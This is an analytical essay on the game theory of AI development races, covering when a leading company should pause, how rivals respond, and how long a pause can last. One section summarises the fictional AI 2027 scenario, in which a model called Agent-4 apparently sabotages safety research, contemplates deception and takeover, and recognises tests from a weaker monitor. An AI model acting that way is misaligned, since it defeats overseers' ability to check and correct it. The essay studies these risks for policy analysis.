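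In an ordinary race, a company has more reason to quit if its rival won't. Suppose a research project costs 60 and leads to a prize of 100. It is worth 40 to a firm working alone, but −10 to each of two firms with equal chances of winning. One of them should leave, but each would prefer that the other did. If neither knows what the other will do, each might stay with a probability of 80 percent, which gives staying and leaving the same expected value of zero. Miltersen and Schwartz (2007), in *Real Options With Uncertain Maturity and Competition*, found a similar outcome for two identical firms that pay for research until one succeeds. In one of their three equilibria, each firm has some chance of dropping out at every moment.

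A firm that leaves such a race loses nothing more, but an AI company could still suffer after leaving if its rival's system causes a catastrophe.

### When everyone shares the catastrophe

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy AGI. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for two companies. V is the value of a safe system, π the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe. S is the second-place player's share of V.

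Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. If S is below one half, leading is better than following when

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

But leading has a positive expected value only when

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, each player deploys to stop the other from deploying first, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

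Suppose deployment costs 10, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 1,000. A player will deploy for any prize above 10.5, but needs a prize of 63.2 to break even. If the catastrophe cost each player 2,000, the break-even prize would rise to 115.8, but the deployment threshold would stay at 10.5. Even a 90 percent chance of catastrophe would raise the deployment threshold only to 100.

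Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Only the country that strikes then has to fear retaliation, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

These payoffs leave out the case where both players wait. Waiting together is worth zero, which is better than leading or following anywhere in the suicide region, so a player who was sure the other would wait should wait too. By Weeds's condition, both can keep waiting only if neither would ever gain by deploying first. If the prize keeps growing and the winner takes all of it, one of them eventually would gain, and fear of this can bring deployment forward to Tan's first threshold.

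### Believing oneself the safer player

The cost of a catastrophe stops cancelling if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of leading is then

π(own) × V − I + D × [π(own) − π(rival)]

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If a player puts its own risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and its rival's at 10 percent, the premium adds 50 to the incentive to deploy first when the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, and 100 when the loss is 2,000. The players most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Both players may believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people could each take a risky step alone, and the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to impose it on everyone.

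Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would not stop the race. It would raise the players' estimates of D. That would have no effect if they think the risks are equal, and would make them hurry if each thinks itself safer than the others. In Tan's account, a disaster helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs.

### How much liability would stop the race?

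One way to change the payoffs is to make the leader alone pay a penalty P if its system proves unsafe. With S = 0, leading is then better than following when

V > [I + (1 − π)P] / π

The break-even prize is [I + (1 − π)D] / π, so the two thresholds are equal when P = D, which means the leader owes a penalty as large as the loss each player would suffer, on top of its own share of the damage. In the example, a penalty of 1,000 raises the first threshold from 10.5 to 63.2 and eliminates the suicide region.

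The first version of Tan's paper gives a different formula, P ≥ S × [I + (1 − π)D] / (1 − S). It implies that a winner-takes-all race, where S is zero, needs no penalty. This contradicts the paper's equations, which give P = D. Tan has since replaced the formula and chosen a stricter target, the point at which a planner who counts both players' losses would deploy. The penalty must then be 2D, or 2,000 in the example, which raises the threshold to 115.8.

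A global catastrophe might leave no court to collect the penalty, so a company would have to put the money in escrow before deployment, and no company could raise enough. Sharing the prize avoids that problem. If a treaty guaranteed the second player half of V, going first would bring no extra income and would still cost I, so neither player would hurry.

### The launch example with a rival

In the launch example at p = 5 percent, launching is worth 45 and pausing is worth 60.5. Now let q be the chance that a rival launches during the pause, with a system that also has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If the rival's system is safe, the company still earns 20 by coming second. If it is misaligned, the company bears the loss of 1,000. A rival launch therefore leaves a company that paused with

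−15 + 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −46

Pausing is worth 60.5 − 106.5q, where q is the chance that at least one rival launches, so pausing beats launching only if q is below about 15 percent. This condition is harder to meet when there are several rivals. If two rivals each have an independent 10 percent chance of launching, q is 19 percent.

If the rival is certain to launch, launching is better than pausing by 45 − (−46) = 91. The company loses 76 in expected profit by coming second and 15 by pausing. The cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect this gap, since the company faces the same 5 percent risk either way. But it does matter if the rival might hold back:

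| Cost of a catastrophe | Value of launching | Launch only if q is above | Launching minus pausing if the rival is certain to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 15% | 91 |
| 2,000 | −5 | 38% | 91 |
| 5,000 | −155 | 67% | 91 |
| 10,000 | −405 | 84% | 91 |

Tan's result is the extreme case, where q is 100 percent. At any lower q, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to stop.

Abandoning the model no longer yields zero, because the rival may still launch. If the rival is certain to launch, abandoning is worth 0.95 × 20 − 50 = −31. At any p, launching is then worth 80(1 − p) more than abandoning. The company should launch even if it thinks its model is more likely than not to be misaligned, as long as the rival's model is equally likely to be misaligned.

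### Which assumptions matter most?

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption in Tan's model that the game ends with the first deployment, so only one dangerous system gets launched. In reality, a rival might launch its own system anyway. If each system had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 9.75 percent if both launched, compared with 5 percent if the company stayed out. The cost of a catastrophe would then no longer cancel out when comparing the two choices. With these payoffs, if a catastrophe cost more than 1,500, the company should abandon its system even if the rival were certain to launch.

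The claim that a warning shot would not deter the company also depends on the company being nearly certain that its rival will go ahead. Suppose an incident raises p from 5 to 20 percent for both systems. The company should then launch only if q is above 65 percent, up from 15 percent. The rival may have seen the same incident, which could lower q.

Winner-takes-all competition matters less to the company than one might expect. If coming second paid 50 instead of 20, the cutoff for q would rise only from 15 to 20 percent. This kind of competition matters more to everyone else, because the profit the company loses by coming second goes to its rival. If the company valued the rival's profit as highly as its own, it would pause at any q below about 48 percent. Much of the pressure to race in this example therefore comes from the company wanting the profit to go to itself rather than its rival.

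Equal risk is a convenient assumption, but companies differ in their methods and care. If the rival's system had a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, the cutoff for q would fall from 15 to 10 percent. If it had a 1 percent chance, the cutoff would rise to 24 percent. When the rival is certain to launch and only the first launch carries any risk, the company should go first if

p < 7.3% + 0.93 × (the rival's probability of misalignment)

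If the rival's risk is 10 percent, the company would launch at any p below 16.5 percent. It might launch the more dangerous system to earn the larger profit. A company that says it is racing for safety's sake should go first only if its system is the safer one.

In the example, the rival's decision to launch also doesn't depend on what the company does, although a visible pause might persuade the rival to pause too. In Tan's analysis of players who can monitor each other, a leader who confirms that its rival is far behind can safely take its time, but near the end, a player who sees the other about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. A rival that sees it is behind may also give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, found that even a tiny head start can keep rivals out of a race if a firm that is behind can't leapfrog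 the leader. A long pause by the leader could let the rival leapfrog it.

### The committee's choice in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, describes a company facing this decision. OpenBrain, the leading American company, relies on a system called Agent-4 for most of its research. An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, but the probes are prone to false alarms. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind.

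A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, as the worried researchers want. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The scenario then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

The payoffs from the launch example can show what each side has to believe, if continuing with Agent-4 counts as launching and giving it up counts as abandoning. Suppose the committee put the chance that Agent-4 was misaligned at 20 percent before seeing the findings, and that the findings are four times as likely if it is misaligned as if it isn't. The probability of misalignment is then 50 percent. Continuing is worth −450, and abandoning Agent-4 is worth −490 if DeepCent then deploys an equally dangerous system.

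To vote for continuing, a member must be at least 92 percent sure DeepCent would go ahead. Even if DeepCent is certain to do so, the member must think its system is at least 46 percent likely to be misaligned. A risk that high is possible, since DeepCent built its system from a stolen OpenBrain model and is also in a hurry. The member must also believe OpenBrain can prevent DeepCent's launch by staying ahead. If it can't, the world may end up with two dangerous systems.

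A member who wants to stop has to reject only one of these beliefs. But if the member thinks Agent-4 has just a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, pausing becomes harder to justify than continuing. With a good test available, a pause is worthwhile only if the chance that DeepCent goes ahead during it is below about 15 percent.

The members may also disagree about how bad it would be to lose to China. So far, coming second to a safe system has been worth 20. A member who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe would put it at −500. If each system has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, that member should continue if DeepCent is more than 60 percent likely to go ahead, whereas the threshold was 92 percent when coming second was worth 20.

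As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. This helps only if the training and monitoring work, which is doubtful in the scenario because Agent-4 is much more capable than its monitor and can recognise the tests. In a note, *AI 2027* calls slowing down the better choice but does not endorse everything that follows.

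*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors that are one month behind. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of continuing during a pause, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one continued. With the original payoffs, a committee that thought every system was 50 percent likely to be misaligned should still stop, while a committee that thought the probability was 5 percent should continue.

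## Would rivals stop if one company stopped?

A rival will probably stop too if it can see that the company has stopped, agrees about the danger and expects the stop to last. The rival will carry on if the danger is small compared with the profit from advancing. Between these two cases, both companies may race even though each would earn more if they slowed down together, because each expects the other to race. Game theorists have worked out how the chance that a rival goes ahead, which the previous section treated as fixed, depends on what the rival can see, gain and lose.

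### Two companies that stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that advance at the same speed until each stops permanently. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company is advancing, a disaster could end both companies' profits forever. Both companies know the hazard, which depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built and face no further danger, so the model has step hazard but no state hazard.

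A company should stop when

proportional gain in profit from advancing ≤ hazard rate

Suppose a company expects profits worth 1,000, and another month of progress would raise all its later profits by 2 percent, or 20. If that month also carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out those profits, the expected loss is 10, so the company should continue. It should stop when the monthly chance of disaster reaches 2 percent.

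The gain from advancing depends on where the rival is, and Fudenberg and Koh use two extreme cases to bound how far the technology goes. The lower bound is where a monopolist, a company whose rival never started, would stop. The upper bound is where a company would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop advancing. Such a company overestimates its gain, because the rival actually keeps up and takes back the market share.

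One of the paper's examples shows how far apart these points can be. Two companies compete for shares of a market. Progress raises the market's value to each company by 30 percent a year, and a company that pulls ahead also gains share. The hazard rate starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year. The table also gives the date that would be best for the two companies if they could commit to stopping together.

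| Who decides | Gain from advancing at that point | Stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies, under a binding agreement | 30% a year | 1.0 years | 22% |
| A monopolist (lower bound) | 43% a year | 1.9 years | 44% |
| A company that treats its rival as frozen (upper bound) | 80% a year | 3.5 years | 78% |

Under an agreement, neither company can win customers from the other, so both have less to gain from continuing and stop sooner than they would without one. Without an agreement, the paper's model has an equilibrium, with these numbers, in which both companies stop at the upper bound. The bound limits how far they race, but stopping there is not safe.

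### Why a visible stop is matched

Suppose both companies have advanced for 3.5 years and one of them stops. With its rival stopped, the other company would raise its profit by at most 80 percent a year by advancing. The hazard rate has already reached 80 percent and is still rising, so the other company stops too.

The first company can work this out before it moves. If it stops, the race ends. If it continues, it can do no better than a company whose rival has stopped, and even that company would prefer to stop. So neither company goes past the upper bound, as long as each sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational.

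If one company stopped earlier, after one year, its rival would carry on until 2.3 years. The rival would stop then, rather than at 3.5 years as in a race, because it would already have 79 percent of the market and little share left to win. The early stop would lower the chance of disaster from 78 to 54 percent, but it would leave the company that stopped with 21 percent of the market instead of half. The company would not stop this early for profit, though it might if it counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

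Fudenberg and Koh suspect the effect could reverse if the company in second place also adds to the danger. If that company quit, the race would be safer for the leader, which might then go further.

More danger shortens the race in this model because both companies can stop and so avoid a catastrophe. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy, so the cost of a catastrophe cancels out in that model.

The result changes if the technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped, because each company then considers how much further progress would add to a risk it already bears. The same added risk matters less when the existing risk is high, since the company's future is already worth less. At 10 percent interest, raising a permanent hazard from 5 to 6 percent a year lowers a company's value by about 6 percent, but raising it from 20 to 21 percent lowers it by only about 3 percent. A company that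 could gain 5 percent by advancing would therefore stop in the first case and continue in the second.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Companies cannot always tell whether a rival has stopped training. If one stops and the other doesn't notice, the first falls behind while the danger continues. If the rival would take long enough to notice, stopping first is never worthwhile, and both companies may race until disaster.

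In the paper's example, a company's progress raises its own profit by 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 percent, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the hazard rate is 100 percent a year. With these numbers, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if companies take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first, so they may hold out for a while. If companies notice quickly, the expected overshoot past the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

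Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company might be a "crazy type" that never stops. The level of trust is the probability that a rival is rational. Two rational companies can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows.

Faster detection helps the company that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also means that a company loses less by cheating on an agreed stopping date and continuing until the other has visibly stopped. This table applies the paper's formulas to the same example.

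| Average delay in noticing a stop | Trust needed to stop on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first | Result if trust is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 23.8% | Both may stop, or both may race forever |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | Both race forever |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | A company can afford to stop first |

At 8 percent trust, shortening the detection delay from three years to two makes things worse, because an agreed date no longer works and detection is still too slow for anyone to stop first. Better detection helps only when the delay falls to about six months.

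The paper divides trust into three zones:

- **Low trust.** Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- **Medium trust.** Rational companies may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. Neither is willing to stop first.
- **High trust.** Stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise hold out for long. The chance that two rational companies race forever is at most the square of (odds at the edge of the zone ÷ odds that the rival is rational). With a six-month delay and 50 percent trust, this is less than 1 percent. Just inside the zone, the limit is close to 100 percent and guarantees almost nothing.

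The medium zone disappears when detection is fast, as in the last two rows of the table.

These trust levels are low because the danger in the example is so great that almost any chance of ending the race is worth taking. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is 20 percent, a company's own progress raises its profit by 15 percent, and its rival's progress lowers that profit by 10 percent. With a six-month delay, the company then needs 24 percent trust to stop first.

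A rational rival may behave like the type that never stops because it thinks the hazard is low. Two companies that read the same ambiguous evidence of misalignment differently could end up in the low-trust zone even if both are rational and each knows the other is. The model leaves out this disagreement because everyone in it knows the hazard.

### When a pause can end

Most proposals for a pause would let companies restart. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time, from a full pause to top speed. In the model, safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate, slower than a company at top speed. There is danger only while the leading technology is above the level safety has reached, so the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up.

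The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In one, both companies always race. In the other, called pacing, the company behind races until it catches up while the leader slows down or pauses, at least if safety is not too far behind. The two companies then advance together at the same speed as safety.

Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is constant above the safety level, there are three regions:

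- **Hazard below (1 − g)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the disaster.
- **Hazard between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.** Either pattern can be an equilibrium. Both companies would prefer to pace, but a company whose rival will always race does best to race as well.
- **Hazard above (1 − g)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. Slowing down for a while pays even if the rival never does.

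If the hazard grows as the technology gets further ahead of safety, the paper uses the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

For example, if α is 30 percent, β is 22 percent, the interest rate is 10 percent and safety advances at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 4 and 15 percent a year. If safety advanced at three quarters of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 7.5 percent, because companies would give up less growth by pacing. Faster safety research therefore makes cooperation easier as well as reducing the danger directly. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

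Companies can also sustain a pause by threatening to race. Each pauses as long as the other does, and if either resumes, both race forever. This threat is credible in the middle region because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

### Secret models

Cheating is easier when companies can hide their most capable AI systems. In one version of the formal model, companies see a rival's progress only when it deploys a system, after a fixed lag. Only deployed systems earn money or create danger. A company that secretly raced during the lag would build a lead before its rival could respond and keep it in the race that followed.

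The table uses the same example. The last column shows the longest time that two equally advanced companies would wait for safety to catch up rather than race.

| Yearly hazard above the safety level | What can happen | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Longest wait for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Racing | None | None |
| 4.2% | Racing or pacing | 4 months | 5 months |
| 5% | Racing or pacing | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
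| 8% | Racing or pacing | 5.9 years | 5.1 years |
| 20% | Pacing | No limit | 8.0 years |

A few months of secrecy prevents pacing only if the hazard is barely above the lower cutoff, but the companies may not know which row applies to them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal internal progress before deployment. The companies would then not have to wait for a product launch to learn that a rival had broken away.

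### Why permanent and reversible stops give different results

If stops are permanent and visible, two rational companies cannot race forever once the hazard exceeds what they gain by advancing, because a company that sees its rival stop for good knows that it can safely stop too. They can race forever if pauses are reversible, even when they see each other perfectly and would both earn more by slowing down, since each has to guess whether a paused rival will restart next month.

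A reversible pause also has advantages. A company that pauses and gets no response can return to the race, which gives its rival a reason to cooperate. A pause also gives safety research time to catch up, after which both companies can advance again without danger. *Racing to Ruin* leaves out safety research, so its companies gain nothing from waiting except an end to the risk.

Both papers assume that a disaster costs the companies only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted society's losses. In the example with a 3 percent hazard, the companies race because it is more profitable for them, so the example doesn't show that racing is good for the public.

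Earlier papers on races cover different questions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), developers decide only once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, so none can respond if a rival stops. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time in which players who wait can learn more. This gives waiting an option value, which it lacks in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models because the companies already know the danger.

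### Should a safety-minded company stop alone?

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that safety-minded companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that their employees should resign. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. If it did, a company that had already stopped alone would have given up its place in the race and much of its chance to make the outcome safer.

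*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) summarises the fallback that Alexander calls Plan C. Under this plan, the safety-minded companies first build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander calls a mutual pause that includes governments his first choice and a pause among the most safety-minded companies his second. He compares stopping alone to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

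Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that a company stopping while its rivals continue is only the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company announce a halt to its capability research and move the staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals don't follow, it resumes training. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating one definition with every rival.

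Alexander and Irving disagree about how rivals would respond. Alexander's objection matters most if rivals would carry on. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, makes that assumption explicit, saying that trailing companies would catch up and that companies without a lead would take more risks. Irving thinks rivals might also stop, and that the loss would be limited if they didn't.

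Fudenberg and Koh's models support Alexander when the hazard is low. In the example with reversible pauses, a rival that faces a 3 percent hazard will race whatever the leader does. At 20 percent, the leader should slow down in its own interest. Suppose it has a six-month lead and has just reached the safety level. Racing forever is worth 4.5 times its current yearly profit, while pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 4.8 times, because the leader avoids a year of danger.

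At 8 percent, a trial like Irving's can be a good gamble:

| Lead over the rival | Value of racing forever (in current yearly profits) | Slow down, and the rival then paces | Slow down, and the rival then races | Slow down if the rival's chance of pacing is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 15.0 | 9.4 | 11% |
| 1 year | 10 | 13.6 | 8.8 | 25% |
| 2 years | 10 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 60% |

In this model, the leader lets its rival catch up before they advance together, so a company with a larger lead has more to lose.

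A rival that intends to cooperate still races until it draws level, so until then it behaves just like a rival that will never slow down. In this calculation, a company with a six-month lead that paced for three months and then resumed racing would lose only about 2 percent of its value, but it would learn nothing about its rival's intentions. To learn them from the rival's behaviour alone, it would have to pace for a full year and lose its whole lead. For a quicker answer, it would need the rival to make a commitment that outsiders can check.

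Plan C has a timing problem. In the example with a 5 percent hazard, two companies that are level will pause only if safety can catch up within 1.8 years. If they race until the last moment, they may be so far ahead of safety that neither still wants to wait. But both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the companies are equally dangerous, so neither model can be used to test Alexander's main worry, that the companies left in the race would be the careless ones.

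### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Alexander thinks it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do than to get them to pause unconditionally. Irving disagrees, arguing that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Irving's proposal only partly avoids this problem. The company can start its pause without judging anyone else's behaviour, but it has to decide later whether the others have followed. Suppose 90 percent of companies that had stopped would release nothing new for three months, and so would 60 percent of companies still training in secret. Three months without a release has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a stop. A company that initially put the probability that its rival had stopped at 30 percent would raise it to only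 39 percent.

Plan C requires harder judgements, because the companies must recognise when AI becomes too dangerous and, later, the last moment before a rival catches up. A company that hesitates over the first judgement keeps racing, whereas a company following Irving's plan stays paused if it hesitates over whether others have joined. Which mistake is worse depends on the danger and on the rival, but a company that usually waits for clear evidence should expect to make the one its plan leads to.

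*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to restrain development, progress in safety, and the ability to evaluate risk as separate requirements. Fudenberg and Koh take the last two as given, but real companies have to agree on how dangerous their models are before they can agree that it is time to stop.

Mowshowitz accepts that much of the hope may rest on the fallback, but expects reasonable unilateral stops to help even then. Vitalik objects to Plan C because every company can believe that it is the responsible one and use that as a reason to accelerate. If several companies do this, the plan creates the race it was meant to win. Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but argues that a failed attempt to bargain doesn't oblige the better side to surrender.

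A company could combine the two proposals by announcing in advance how long it will pause, what rivals must do for the pause to continue, and who will check. Rivals would then know they could end the race by stopping, and the company would have less room to reinterpret the evidence when it wanted to restart.

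## How long a pause can a leading company afford, and when should it come?

A leading company can pause without falling behind for about as long as its closest rival would need to catch up. If a pause is worthwhile, it should usually last that long and start early, while most of the danger is still ahead. Based on estimates of America's lead over China, a pause could last about a year. Whether a year is enough depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

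In real-options terms, a company's option to wait lasts only as long as its lead. Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of 2.6 years if the risk of a launch is 20 percent and halves every year, which would bring the risk down to about 3 percent. A company whose rival would catch up after one year has to decide while the risk is still 10 percent.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, puts America's lead at four to eight months, according to Gan. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. A halt would slow China too, according to the group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. These estimates compare countries, but a company that pauses alone may have American rivals much closer behind it.

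### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Gan, an economist whose model of state and step hazard came up earlier, treats this year as a deadline. In the model, a regulator wants to guarantee two things:

- The monthly hazard never rises above a fixed ceiling.
- No new level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This covers every level because a rival could overtake the company at any of them.

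The model covers one company's "takeoff period", which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months. Better AI also speeds up the research, so the company makes the second half of its progress in the last three months.

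Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard.

The scenario's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's own judgments, which the group offered as an example and called highly uncertain. It supposed that the takeoff period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposed that independent risk assessments and a legal limit on risk would reduce that chance to about 40 percent.

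Gan then assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, would achieve the same 40 percent. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Most of the results depend on this figure, which is the scenario's safety productivity.

### The minimum safety productivity

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.84 times.

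Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns to computing power. Giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power therefore makes it only 2.74 times as fast. At that speed a halving takes 2.94 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and the 12-month lead.

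If safety research is less productive than assumed, it will take more than 17.2 months. Below 57 percent of the assumed productivity (17.2 / 30), it will take more than the 30 months available, and the company cannot keep both promises, even by slowing down or reordering the work. The regulator would then have to accept a higher ceiling or a longer delay.

### Learn, then replay

Even at 57 percent, the company would need to spend all its computing power on safety for the whole 30 months, leaving none to develop the model. Gan's "learn, then replay" plan is one a company could actually carry out.

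The company stops capability research for the first year and puts everything into safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year. It can then do the capability research it would have done without the pause, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it reaches each capability level exactly a year late. The other seven eighths go to safety research.

The table applies Gan's formulas to several leads, with the same ceiling. Productivity is a percentage of the assumed value.

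| Lead | No plan works if productivity is below | Learn, then replay works if productivity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 78% | 103% |
| 8 months | 66% | 82% |
| 12 months | 57% | 69% |
| 24 months | 41% | 48% |

With a four-month lead, the plan fails even if safety research is as productive as assumed. With a one-year lead, it still works if research is almost a third less productive than that. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, some other plan might work, but Gan doesn't identify one.

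With a year's lead and productivity at 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Full speed carries a 75 percent chance, even at the assumed productivity. The plan's risk is much lower because the hazard reaches its ceiling only at the very end. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent.

Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, but they get nothing for the first 30 months. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing anyway, but a company without revenue for two and a half years would struggle to pay for it.

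Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce what customers lose under the plan. A company that could rule out productivity lower than assumed would need only 7.5 months of learning, and could then give customers 39 percent of its computing power during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would again be about 8 percent.

The "learn, then replay" plan also relies on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value over the takeoff period, it would need 107 percent of the assumed productivity, even with a full year's lead.

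The fixed deadline is also a simplification, because rivals may react to a pause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three racing companies that finish the takeoff period in 18 months. A common rule that was best for all three would lengthen that period to 69 months. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partially, and the risk falls much less.

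### Early and late pauses

An early pause gives safety research more of the danger to work on. For a company that later resumes at the pace it would have had anyway,

benefit of a month's pause = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − hazard of standing still

The danger still ahead is the sum of all future monthly hazards. At the start it is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The table applies Gan's formulas to a company that keeps safety research at its usual share during the pause.

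| Start of the pause | Danger still ahead | Danger removed by a month's research | Danger added by standing still | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A pause helps less late in the period, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. For this company, a pause that starts after month 15.9 does more harm than good. That cutoff moves to month 16.7 if the company shifts its research computing power to safety, and to month 14.8 if it gives it all to customers.

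Some of the benefit remains even if the company learns nothing from safety research. A 12-month pause then lowers the risk if it starts before month 12.8, and lowers it by about 5 percentage points if it starts immediately. Computing power grows during the pause, so the company passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards and spends less time exposed to each model's state hazard. This result assumes that step hazard depends only on how far the company advances. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the pause could increase the risk.

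A company that cares only about the danger should pause for its whole lead or not at all. When the lessons from research keep their value, each month of research reduces the danger ahead and the risk of staying paused by the same proportion, so if the first month is worthwhile, later months are too.

Bostrom and others argue for a late pause because the company would then have better models to study and to help with the safety work. In August, the AI Futures Project argued that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can contribute to alignment research.

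Gan tests this with a year-long pause that moves research computing power to safety. The company then replays the rest of its original path.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that keeps its value | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
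| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying the pause makes a noticeable difference only if research becomes more productive and early lessons also lose their value. Even then, it lowers the risk by just 3 points. How long early lessons stay useful matters more than when the pause starts, since losing half of them doubles the risk that remains after the pause.

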